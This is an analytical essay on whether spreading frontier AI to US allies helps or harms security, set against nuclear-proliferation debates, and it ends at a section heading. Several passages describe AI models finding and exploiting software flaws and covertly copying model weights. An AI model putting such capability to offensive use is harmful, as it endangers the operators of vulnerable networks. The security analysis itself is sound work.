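# The spread of dual-use frontier AI among allied governments and its effects on security

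## What is spreading, and what security means here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies, most of them American, build these systems, which can write software, work on scientific problems and search computer programs for weaknesses. Governments allied with the United States want them, partly to protect their own networks and partly because they fear falling behind. It is an open question whether these allies become safer or less safe as more of them get such systems.

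Much of the thinking about the spread of frontier AI borrows from the study of nuclear weapons, where scholars have argued for decades over whether more nuclear states would mean fewer wars. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth keeping because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, and because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But while a state more or less either has a nuclear warhead or doesn't, it can "have" a frontier AI system in several different ways, so anyone counting the holders must first decide which of those ways qualify.

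### Why one system serves defender and attacker

A frontier system is essentially a very large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network huge amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that can be copied very cheaply, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

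Frontier AI is also dual use, meaning that it serves both civil and military purposes, or both defensive and offensive ones. Computer security is the plainest example. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash the program or take control of the machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used the company's new model to look for such flaws. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model searched the code for likely weak points, ran the program to test each guess, and produced a report with a demonstration that the flaw was real. The program's maintainers need that report to write a repair, and an intruder would want the same report as the first step of a break-in, so the work is the same for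 both up to that point.

Developers may not be able to supply a model that is good at repairing software flaws but not at exploiting them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved strong at both, a month after the company had described an earlier model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues write that they had not trained Mythos Preview for this purpose, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which helped both patching and exploiting. These are a developer's statements about its own product. Sceptics cited by the research institute Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic's model is less exceptional than its launch suggested, but more than one supplier can provide the capability.

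Even strictly defensive use gives attackers information, because anyone can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported research by Anthropic in which the model turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours, work that used to take weeks. So a government that finds and fixes flaws quickly makes itself safer, but it may for some days increase the risk to an ally that runs the same software and installs repairs slowly.

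### Hosted access, possession and production

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing an AI system in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. That scale describes a developer's choices about public access. For relations between states, a coarser division based on who can stop the holder from using the model is more useful.

Hosted access is the use of a model that stays on its supplier's computers and that the supplier can cut off. The holder sends requests and receives answers. Some suppliers also let customers adapt the model by further training, but they keep the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) restates researcher Toby Shevlane's idea of "structured access", in which the supplier can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do, and revoke their access. Short of revoking access, the supplier can limit the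 number of requests or block some kinds of request for some customers.

A supplier can end access but cannot take back what the holder has already learned. A ministry that spent three months looking for flaws in its own systems keeps the list when its access ends. That list is also the most valuable thing a thief could take from the ministry. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and an attacker can use the record of a flaw as instructions until someone repairs it. A thief might also take login details, but the supplier can cancel those once it discovers the theft. Hosted access carries a different risk for a government, because its questions pass through a foreign company's machines and could show that company where the government's defences are weak.

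Possession means holding a copy of the weights and running them without the supplier. The holder can use the model on a secret network with no outside connection, retrain it on its own data and remove the safeguards. This takes a lot of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) stresses that weights are of little use without the computing infrastructure to serve them. A ministry with the weights and a few dozen chips may get less use out of the model than one with a good hosted contract.

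The supplier cannot take back a copy of a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models that developers publish for anyone to download, and it applies equally to a copy given to one government in confidence. The supplier can still withhold the next model. The delivered weights do not change as the frontier advances, so an ally that receives no successor will, after a year or so, have a good model that is no longer frontier AI, though it may still be good enough to attack a badly defended network.

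A thief can take the weights themselves, and the comparison with warheads fails badly here because the theft can leave nothing missing. As SecurityWeek noted in a discussion of work by the research organisation RAND, a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner never learns of the loss. The RAND study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, grades protection in five security levels. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists the settings where they found that weights need guarding, from the training cluster to installations on a customer's own premises. Every ally that takes a copy adds premises to guard, with their own staff and security standards.

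A leak can also turn hosted access into possession. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Production is the ability to train one's own frontier models. A producer does not depend on anyone else's model and can choose whom to supply with its own, but a chip supplier can still refuse to deliver more chips. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, states that only a few countries produce frontier models, although many groups are not far behind. A producer also has more to lose from theft, because it holds the know-how as well as the weights. RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and judges it harder to protect than weights, because it is spread through an organisation rather than stored in one file.

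### Some hard cases

A government institute that only tests models has the most limited form of hosted access. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos Preview against simulated networks. In the United States, the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before those models go to other "trusted partners". A government that gets a model on such terms learns what capabilities are coming and can warn others. If the terms allow only testing, it cannot use the model on the hospitals' computers or on an adversary's. Britain gains information this way, but listing it as a holder for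 that reason alone would exaggerate the spread.

A ministry has hosted access when it uses a model on the supplier's servers. The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* reported such a plan in May 2026, when Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, spoke of access within two weeks for her government and Japanese companies.

Companies are harder to classify. Suppose a private bank in Tokyo uses the model to find flaws in its payment systems. This makes Japan safer, since an attack on a big bank is an attack on the country. But the Japanese government cannot use the model itself, and a rival has no reason to treat the bank as a new cyber power. Unless the government can direct how the bank uses the model, this looks like commerce with a benefit to security. The distinction is less clear in practice because governments have done some of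 the bargaining, and a bank whose access depends on a meeting between governments is not quite an ordinary customer. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, though Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reported that Japanese banks were still waiting on 2 June.

A state that trains its own model on imported chips produces AI but still depends on the chip exporter. If the exporter cuts off supply, the chips already in the country keep working, so the cut-off takes effect slowly and affects the next model rather than the present one. The quality of the model also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers outside the United States and China, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, that have published safety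 frameworks for advanced models. Publishing a framework shows intent, but it doesn't show that a company can match the leading systems. A state whose best model is two years behind those systems produces AI, but not frontier AI.

The Emirates are the most awkward case because they are customer, host and developer at once. Microsoft has a major partnership with G42, which the Biden administration approved. If an Emirati agency used an American model in an American company's data centre outside Abu Dhabi, it would formally have hosted access, but the data centre would be on Emirati soil. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the worry among those in Washington who favour tight control that a host state could steal the weights more easily with physical access, or seize the data centre if its leaders thought a breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. No government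 has yet done this to an AI data centre, but the argument shows that a supplier's ability to cut off access depends partly on who physically controls the site.

### Who counts as an ally, and what counts as spread

An ally is a state that has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, the leading power in this field. A friendly state cooperates with the United States, perhaps closely, but neither has promised to fight for the other. Japan is an ally, and the United Arab Emirates is a friendly state.

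The treaty is a better dividing line than trust, because trust shifts with every election and because the promise to fight gives an ally its two characteristic fears: abandonment, being left without help, and entrapment, being drawn into someone else's conflict. But the treaty does not show exactly who is trusted. In Winter-Levy's account, the advocates of control would share the best technology with a small club made up of the English-speaking intelligence partners, major treaty allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. They would leave out India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and also Türkiye, which belongs to NATO. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the American order issued in June never defines "trusted partners", so an allied government cannot tell from the text whether it might be one.

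Proliferation here means an increase in the number of states that have a capability, whether through hosted access, possession or production. It is distinct from economic adoption, which is how many people and firms in a country use AI and for how much of their work. Pruet and colleagues estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models. Chatbot subscribers have the public product, and suppliers can keep the strongest security functions out of it, so having subscribers does not make a country a holder. If it did, the term would be useless because proliferation would already be complete.

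A government may also obtain the best model available and make little use of it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, argues that the military effect of AI depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation absorbs it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues similarly that the dispute over access to closed models draws attention away from skilled people, supporting software and infrastructure. The number of states that have the capability is an upper limit on the number that can use it well, and the true number may be much lower.

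### Four measures of security

Pruet and colleagues use "international security" to mean the efforts and conditions that maintain peace and stability among states. This definition is reasonable but too broad to test claims against, because almost any technology transfer helps some part of it. Four narrower measures make it possible to say what got better and what got worse.

Deterrence of rivals is the degree to which an adversary expects an attack to fail or to bring more losses than gains. It is hard to observe because when it works, no attack happens.

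Crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, can fall even while deterrence looks strong. Pruet and colleagues describe two nations, one permanently behind the other in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker side waits, because it would lose by attacking and has no unbearable loss to avoid. If AI is about to give the leader a sudden and decisive advantage, the weaker side has a much stronger reason to strike while it can. Nobody knows which case matches the real world, and Pruet and colleagues do not claim to.

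Accidents and misuse include any harm that occurs without a rival government deciding to attack, such as when a system acts beyond its instructions, an official uses it against political opponents, or a criminal obtains a copy. These events leave traces, so researchers can in principle count them, although they would miss an undetected theft of model weights.

Alliance cohesion is allies' readiness to rely on one another and act together. One sign of strain is an ally looking for another supplier. Semafor reported that after Anthropic refused EU regulators access, the French company Mistral was in talks to provide European banks with a security model of its own.

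A single transfer can push these in different directions. Washington might give a front-line ally a copy of a frontier model's weights so that the ally can find and repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid. If the ally had only hosted access, a rival could hope to cut it off from the model on the first day of a war by cutting the undersea cables. With its own copy, the ally can keep repairing the software during an attack, which lowers the rival's chances of shutting down the grid and improves deterrence.

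The rival may already have a hidden route into the ally's grid, kept for an emergency, and during the months of repairs it can see that the route will soon close. It also cannot tell whether the ally is running the model on its own grid or on the rival's. If a crisis comes during those months, the rival has a reason to use the route before losing it, so crisis stability is worse until the repairs are finished. The risk of theft also rises, and stays higher afterward, because there is a second site to break into. If Washington had offered hosted access instead, there would be no second copy to steal, but the ally would worry that Washington could end its access within hours.

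## The argument that possession by more friendly states keeps the peace

The optimistic view of spreading a dangerous capability comes from the debate over nuclear weapons. Its best-known defender, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow increase in the number of nuclear states need not make the world more dangerous and might make war rarer. He meant nuclear states in general, including pairs of bitter enemies. Later writers narrowed the argument to allies of the United States but kept most of his reasoning.

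### Waltz's reasoning

A state can discourage an attack by building defences that make the attack likely to fail, or by threatening to punish the attacker so severely that winning would not be worth it. Waltz uses "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment. An AI model that repaired a power grid's software would count only as defence in his terms, because it hurts nobody.

Nuclear weapons make a threat of punishment very hard to ignore. States seldom run large risks for small gains, and trying for a large gain would provoke a nuclear reply. The defender also tends to be more determined because it is fighting for its own territory. And a state that can punish any invader has less need for extra land as a buffer, which removes an old reason for war.

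Waltz also thinks that nuclear weapons make war easier to predict. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, though both believed their forces were about evenly matched. A leader facing nuclear weapons doesn't need a good estimate of the other side's forces, because the prospect of losing two cities would deter the leader almost as much as the prospect of losing ten. Technical progress matters less too. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, made older battleships obsolete, but an old missile can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better one.

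Waltz sets three requirements for a small nuclear force to deter. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. The force must not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm. And nobody should be able to set off a weapon by accident or without authority. He thought that new nuclear states could meet these requirements because warheads are small and easy to hide. A state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and an attacker would have to find every real one. In 1962, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command would promise to destroy only 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and no president could be comfortable with the risk from the remaining 10%.

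He was also not worried about alliances. Britain got its nuclear weapons with American help, and France got its own at first against American wishes. NATO survived both because the two countries still depended on the United States for much of their defence.

Waltz did not defend a rapid spread of nuclear weapons. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, thought a doubling within a decade would be surprising, and called the slow pace fortunate because rapid change is unsettling. His historical evidence is mostly that the few nuclear states had not used the weapons on one another. This fits his theory, but luck could also explain it.

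### A model of selective spread

The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Riker soon made the argument more formal in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982). They assume that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but probably won't if both do, because each fears retaliation. They conclude that as more states acquire the weapons, the chance of a conflict between two states turning nuclear first rises, then falls, and reaches zero when every state has them. They also use expected utility to model the decision to start a conflict when both sides, one side or neither side has nuclear weapons. In this model, a state multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and compares the total with the value of staying at peace.

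Counting pairs of states shows how a risk can rise and then fall as more states arm. If n of N states are armed, n(N − n) pairs contain exactly one armed state. With ten states, the number of such pairs rises from 9 when one state is armed to 25 when five are, then falls to 0 when all ten are.

| Armed states | Pairs with one armed state | Pairs with two armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
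| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |

If all pairs of states are equally likely to quarrel, and only quarrels between an armed state and an unarmed one can lead to nuclear conflict, the danger is greatest when half the states are armed.

The risk falls to zero only if "unlikely" is treated as "never". Suppose a conflict between an armed and an unarmed state has a chance p of becoming nuclear, and a conflict between two armed states has a smaller chance q. The total risk is then proportional to 9p with one armed state and to 45q with ten. Arming all ten states is therefore more dangerous than arming only one if q is more than a fifth of p. Nobody knows either number, and people who agree on everything else in the model could reasonably disagree about whether q is below that threshold.

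The number of mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, is also a problem for anyone who wants the spread to stop after a few allies. Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, which makes 1,656 mixed pairs. Three more nuclear states would raise the number to 2,172, an increase of 31%, and it would keep rising until more than 80 other states had also acquired the weapons.

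Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the count exaggerates the danger. Someone who wants to arm Japan cares about its relations with China, Russia and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons while Japan does not. A Japanese bomb would remove those three imbalances but create a new one with South Korea. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker conclude that proliferation may be less dangerous than asymmetry. This implies choosing recipients by which nuclear-armed enemies they face, which is a separate matter from their friendliness towards Washington.

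### Sagan's reply

Waltz and the model-builders treat a state as a single decision-maker that wants to survive. Scott Sagan of Stanford University objects that armed forces, not states, keep nuclear weapons, and have their own routines, rivalries and interests. In their joint 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and Sagan draw opposite conclusions from the same history.

Sagan thinks that military organisations can fail each of Waltz's requirements even when their leaders badly want to meet them. Officers tend to see war as likely in the long run, so they are more open than civilians to striking a rival before it grows strong. In the early 1950s some American officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union for this reason. Services also protect their favourite equipment and habits, which can leave weapons exposed. The US Air Force kept its bombers on vulnerable overseas bases until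 outside analysts showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy them. Complicated systems also fail in ways that nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from California, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for the start of an attack. In a review of the debate, Sanaei (2021) notes Sagan's point that even the United States had such mishaps.

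In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan argued that weapons programmes also serve domestic politics, bureaucratic struggles and national prestige. A government that builds a bomb for prestige may not try very hard to hide it well.

Waltz had already answered part of this. He wrote that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He also argued that a small arsenal is easier to look after than the American one. The early nuclear states controlled crude weapons during the years when they were most hostile to one another, and he saw no reason why later ones should do worse. Above all, he thought the penalty for an error is so great that everyone involved has a reason to take care.

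Waltz and Sagan disagree about how far down an organisation the fear of a nuclear accident reaches. A president may be terrified of an accident, but a sergeant following a checklist at four in the morning is mainly tired. Waltz's theory predicts the president's behaviour quite well but is little help in predicting the sergeant's. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, since Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This overstates Sagan's advantage. If nuclear weapons prevented several large conventional wars, the lives saved would count in Waltz's favour even if one nuclear accident happened. That argument holds only if the accident stays small, which neither man can guarantee.

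### What the statistics can settle

Political scientists have tried to test these theories on the historical record. In the usual design, each observation is a pair of states in one year. The researcher records whether the two states fought a war or had a lesser military dispute with each other, and whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. A regression then estimates the effect of the weapons, controlling for other influences on war such as the distance between the states and their relative power.

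In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found results much like what Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had assumed. The odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but disputes and wars were both more likely when only one state had them.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, contested both halves. They noted that the earlier estimates made two nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, a suspiciously large effect. Ordinary regression methods can produce such figures when one category contains no wars, because no finite estimate then fits the data best. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in war between nuclear pairs and other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level disputes but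 not more wars. They thought the most likely reason for the extra disputes was that states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons may help prevent war even if a study finds "no significant difference", because there are so few cases to study. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and several of those, such as Britain and France, would not fight anyway. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons, and in so small a group, whether a researcher counts Kargil as a full war substantially affects the result. Sanaei gives the small number of observations as one reason the studies contradict one another, and more careful statistics can do little about it.

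Michael Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that states are more prone to disputes in the early years after they acquire nuclear weapons. If he is right, allies that all acquired a powerful capability at once would go through their most dispute-prone years together. However, his evidence comes from the same few nuclear states.

Two states that are sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces the idea to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and describes how American strategists worried that it would encourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Their remedy was to make a conventional war in Europe more likely to turn nuclear, which in effect made the situation less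 stable on purpose.

### The version for allies

Friendly proliferation means the spread of a weapon or capability to allies with the leading power's help or consent. The case for it goes beyond Waltz's general argument, because an ally's weapons might also protect other members of the alliance. In *Friendly Proliferation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Chevreuil (2026) traces this idea to the 1950s, when Britain and France were becoming nuclear powers. The economist Thomas Schelling and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter considered what happens when an alliance has separate centres of decision. An adversary then has to predict what more than one government will do, and it can't be confident that all of them will show restraint.

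To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Moscow thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would answer an attack on Germany with nuclear weapons, and a 30% chance that Paris would. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would answer is 65%. But the decisions may not be independent. If France's weapons made Washington feel less responsible for Europe, and Moscow's estimate for Washington fell to 20%, the combined chance would be 44%, lower than the original 50% for Washington alone. Each additional state that can launch nuclear weapons also adds its own risk of launching by mistake.

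Waltz accepted that British and French nuclear weapons strengthened deterrence, because the Soviet Union had to worry that retaliation by either country would set off American forces. Yet he thought the weapons added little to NATO's military strength. Britain and France wanted them partly to influence when the United States would go to war. Weapons that ease an ally's fear of abandonment may therefore increase the risk that its protector is drawn into a war it did not choose.

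The modern debate has mostly been about Asia. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, argued in the 2010s that Washington could neither manage nor quietly tolerate Japanese or South Korean nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, then at a think tank, replied that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before nonproliferation. In his book *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), he reserved allied nuclear weapons for a case where China could defeat even a united coalition's conventional defence. Colby has since become the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, and Chevreuil reports that in office he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe.

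Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond went further in *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, proposing that the United States encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. All three are rich, stable democracies with American treaty guarantees. They are about the best candidates for the argument, so if it fails for them, it is unlikely to work for any other country.

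### Foster's objection and the friends who changed

The best-known answer to this proposal predates it by sixty years and concerned nuclear weapons. In 1965 William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that the case for limited proliferation rested on two implausible premises, that Washington could control the spread as selectively as it liked and that a country with commitments all over the world could stay out of any conflict big enough for nuclear weapons to matter.

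Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, applies Foster's objection to the current debate. Dalton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks selectivity would break down in two ways. First, friendly states would copy each other. If the United States tolerated a German bomb, Poland would probably want one, and a Japanese bomb would push South Korea the same way. Second, adversaries would help their own friends. Russia has already stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Russia and China would have less reason to hold back once the United States had stopped doing so.

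Dalton doesn't claim that a cascade is certain. He grants that a Japanese programme would probably not lead Vietnam to start one, and that earlier exceptions, including the 2005 American deal that opened nuclear trade with India, did not destroy the nonproliferation system. Predictions of uncontrolled spread also have a poor record. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1963 that nothing could stop Europe from getting nuclear weapons if it wanted them, but West Germany and Italy never got them. However, this restraint came about while the United States was working against proliferation with treaties, guarantees and threats. It shows that determined opposition can limit the number of nuclear states, and gives little reason to expect the same restraint if that opposition is relaxed.

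In response to Foster's other premise, Dalton imagines a nuclear-armed Japan in a fight with China over disputed territory. Japan would still expect American help, and China would still plan to strike American forces in the region, whether or not the United States had wanted the fight. Advocates of friendly proliferation hope that it will let the United States do less, but here the United States would face the same risks with less control over them. A nuclear-armed ally might also be bolder. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to try to provoke North Korea so that he could declare martial law. Dalton thinks the episode would have been more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons.

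A friendly state may also stop being friendly. During the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Technology from Pakistan's programme later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya, and some American officials now worry that Pakistan is developing long-range missiles to deter the United States. The Soviet Union gave China nuclear help in the 1950s, but the two governments then fell out, and in 1969 their troops fought on the border.

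These cases show that a partner can change sides, but they are little guide to how often it happens. Pakistan was a partner of convenience and never had the sort of relationship with Washington that Japan or Germany has. China is the closer comparison, since it had a formal treaty of alliance with Moscow. Britain and France, however, have remained allies of the United States through many quarrels, including the Suez crisis. Two cases on each side are too few to calculate a rate. Dalton's better point is that a nuclear arsenal is probably permanent, so an optimist has to predict an ally's politics for as long as the weapons last.

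### Getting across the gap

Even a loyal ally could be attacked in the years between starting a programme and having a working force. Waltz was not very worried about this. He noted that Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 was the first preventive strike on a nuclear programme, and thought it had mainly increased Arab determination. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

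Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, examine the gap most closely. They distinguish two policies Washington might follow. In unmanaged proliferation, it neither stops an ally from acquiring weapons nor helps it much. In managed proliferation, it supplies technology and protection until the ally's weapons are secure, and continues its support afterwards.

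Leaving the ally to build nuclear weapons alone creates three dangers. A rival has a reason to attack or sabotage the programme before it produces a weapon. If the ally does produce weapons, it enters what Montgomery and Yoshihara call a valley of vulnerability, with a few warheads against an enemy that has hundreds. If it eventually builds a secure arsenal, the expense may have weakened its conventional forces, which would encourage the smaller attacks that the stability-instability paradox predicts.

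Japan would face all of this with China. China's stockpile grew from roughly 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing could cut off trade, send its coast guard to the disputed Senkaku Islands or, at worst, attack Japan's nuclear sites with conventional missiles. Waltz would answer that Japan needs only enough warheads to destroy a few cities. But governments tend to plan for the worst case and keep building. Montgomery and Yoshihara quote the political scientist Peter Feaver, who observed that no nation "has ever relied on existential or minimum deterrence for very long."

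American protection would reduce these dangers, but it would also remove most of the reason for the policy, which is to let the United States do less later. During the transition, Washington would have to defend Japan more firmly than before, pay for some of the programme and risk a Chinese attack. Montgomery and Yoshihara conclude that keeping the present guarantee would burden the United States less.

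Their argument is aimed at people who want to save money and reduce commitments, so it does not refute the case for every friendly transfer. Someone who only wants to make Japan harder to attack, and is willing to pay for it, can accept nearly all of their analysis and still favour managed proliferation. The gap would also matter much less for a capability that an ally could receive in working order within a week.

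### How American experts see it

Chevreuil interviewed 42 American specialists from 25 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026, asking each the same 20 questions. Twenty-one of the specialists had held government posts. One question was about how people in the specialist's own circles viewed friendly proliferation. Four answers were explicitly positive, 15 were mixed or described a positive trend, and 21 were negative. The remaining two specialists said their circles did not discuss it.

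The wording makes these numbers hard to interpret. A specialist who opposes the idea could truthfully answer that people around her are warming to it, so the 19 answers in the first two groups cannot be counted as 19 supporters. Chevreuil describes supporters as a small minority and says the sample does not represent the whole profession. She also found that people who knew more about nuclear proliferation were less inclined to favour the idea, while specialists in grand strategy and in particular regions were more open to it. Thirty of the 42 specialists work on nonproliferation and deterrence, so a sample with more regional specialists might well have been more favourable.

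Thirty thought friendly proliferation was unlikely to become official American policy. Seven expected a quieter approach, in which Washington neither helps an ally nor seriously tries to stop it. That would be close to unmanaged proliferation, which is more dangerous for the ally than managed proliferation.

### The argument in six premises

Somebody must be able to see what the holders are doing, a requirement that gets less attention in this debate than it deserves. India's 1974 nuclear test used technology and material that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Dalton recalls that suppliers wrote today's export rules in response. Observation also conflicts with Waltz's requirement that warheads be hidden so that an enemy can't destroy them all, because hidden warheads are hard for friends to inspect.

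The optimistic argument about nuclear weapons can also apply to frontier AI if it is stated in general terms. It then depends on six premises. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a large gain in deterrence could make up for a small failure elsewhere, but a serious failure in any one premise could defeat the argument. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%.

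1. Deterrence: an ally that holds the capability is less likely to suffer an attack.

2. Safe custody: each holder can prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use, including by its own officials and armed forces.

3. Lasting alignment: the holders remain friendly for as long as the capability matters, and the strength they add to the alliance is worth more than the influence over them that the leading power gives up.

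4. Selectivity: the spread stops with the chosen allies. Other states do not copy or steal the capability, and rivals do not respond by arming their own friends.

5. A tolerable transition: rivals put up with the change while it is happening, and do not attack or sabotage an ally before the capability protects it.

6. Observability: the leading power can tell what the holders have and what they do with it, well enough to notice when one of the other premises is failing.

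## Whether advanced AI deters attack or invites it

Nuclear weapons deter because an enemy can picture what would follow an attack on a state that has them. The deterrence premise holds only if frontier AI has a similar effect, and the transition is tolerable only if rivals leave allies alone while they acquire it. Software is a much weaker threat than a warhead, but it may be a better defense because a fix made in one country can protect the others.

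### Threats made with software

Unlike a nuclear warhead, a cyberattack depends on small details of its target. To be able to black out an enemy's capital, a government needs a flaw in the power grid's computers and a way to reach them. A routine update can remove either one, even if the grid's engineers never learn that someone planned an attack.

Doubt about whether retaliation will come matters more when the retaliation would do only modest damage. Suppose a state values a disputed island at 10 units and expects to take it. If a nuclear reply would do it 10,000 units of harm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that reply cancels the gain. A reply that cut off its electricity for a week and did 20 units of harm would need a one-in-two chance to do the same.

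A cyber weapon usually loses much of its value once the enemy has seen it, whereas a state can test a nuclear weapon publicly without making the next one less effective. A cyber weapon relies on an exploit, a program written to take advantage of a particular flaw, and the software's maker can study the exploit and repair the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw in Windows a month earlier, so the tool worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies.

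If a government threatens a specific cyberattack, the enemy can therefore prevent it, but if the threat is vague, the enemy may think it is a bluff. A frontier model eases this problem a little. A government could use up one exploit to prove its skill, and the enemy would have reason to believe that the government could soon find another. This is probably the best case for AI as a deterrent in its own right, but it is weaker if the enemy has a similar model and can look for the same flaws to repair them.

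A deterrent must also survive a first strike. Model weights would survive one, since an ally can hide copies in a dozen places. The machines that run them are more exposed, because large data centres need a lot of power and are hard to hide from satellites. An ally with hosted access doesn't control the machines. It could prepare exploits in peacetime and store them on a laptop, but they would stop working as the enemy updated its software.

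The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may also struggle to tell which country launched it. An enemy can usually see where a missile came from, but an intruder in a network can work through computers in other countries and imitate another group's methods. If Japan and four other allies all used the same American model, an attack by any of them might look much the same, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong ally or against the United States. Some confusion could make a rival more careful. Schelling and Wohlstetter expected separate nuclear forces to have a similar effect. It could also tempt an ally to attack in the hope that another country would be blamed.

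All these weaknesses concern punishment. The deterrence premise requires only that an ally suffer fewer attacks, which it could also achieve by making attacks fail. Waltz counted that as defence. Britain is a discouraging early case. It has nuclear weapons, a NATO guarantee and an institute that tests the newest models. Yet its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks British infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. This is a forecast, and Britain might face even more attacks without its advantages, but the agency evidently doesn't expect them to keep attackers away.

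### What the models did in tests

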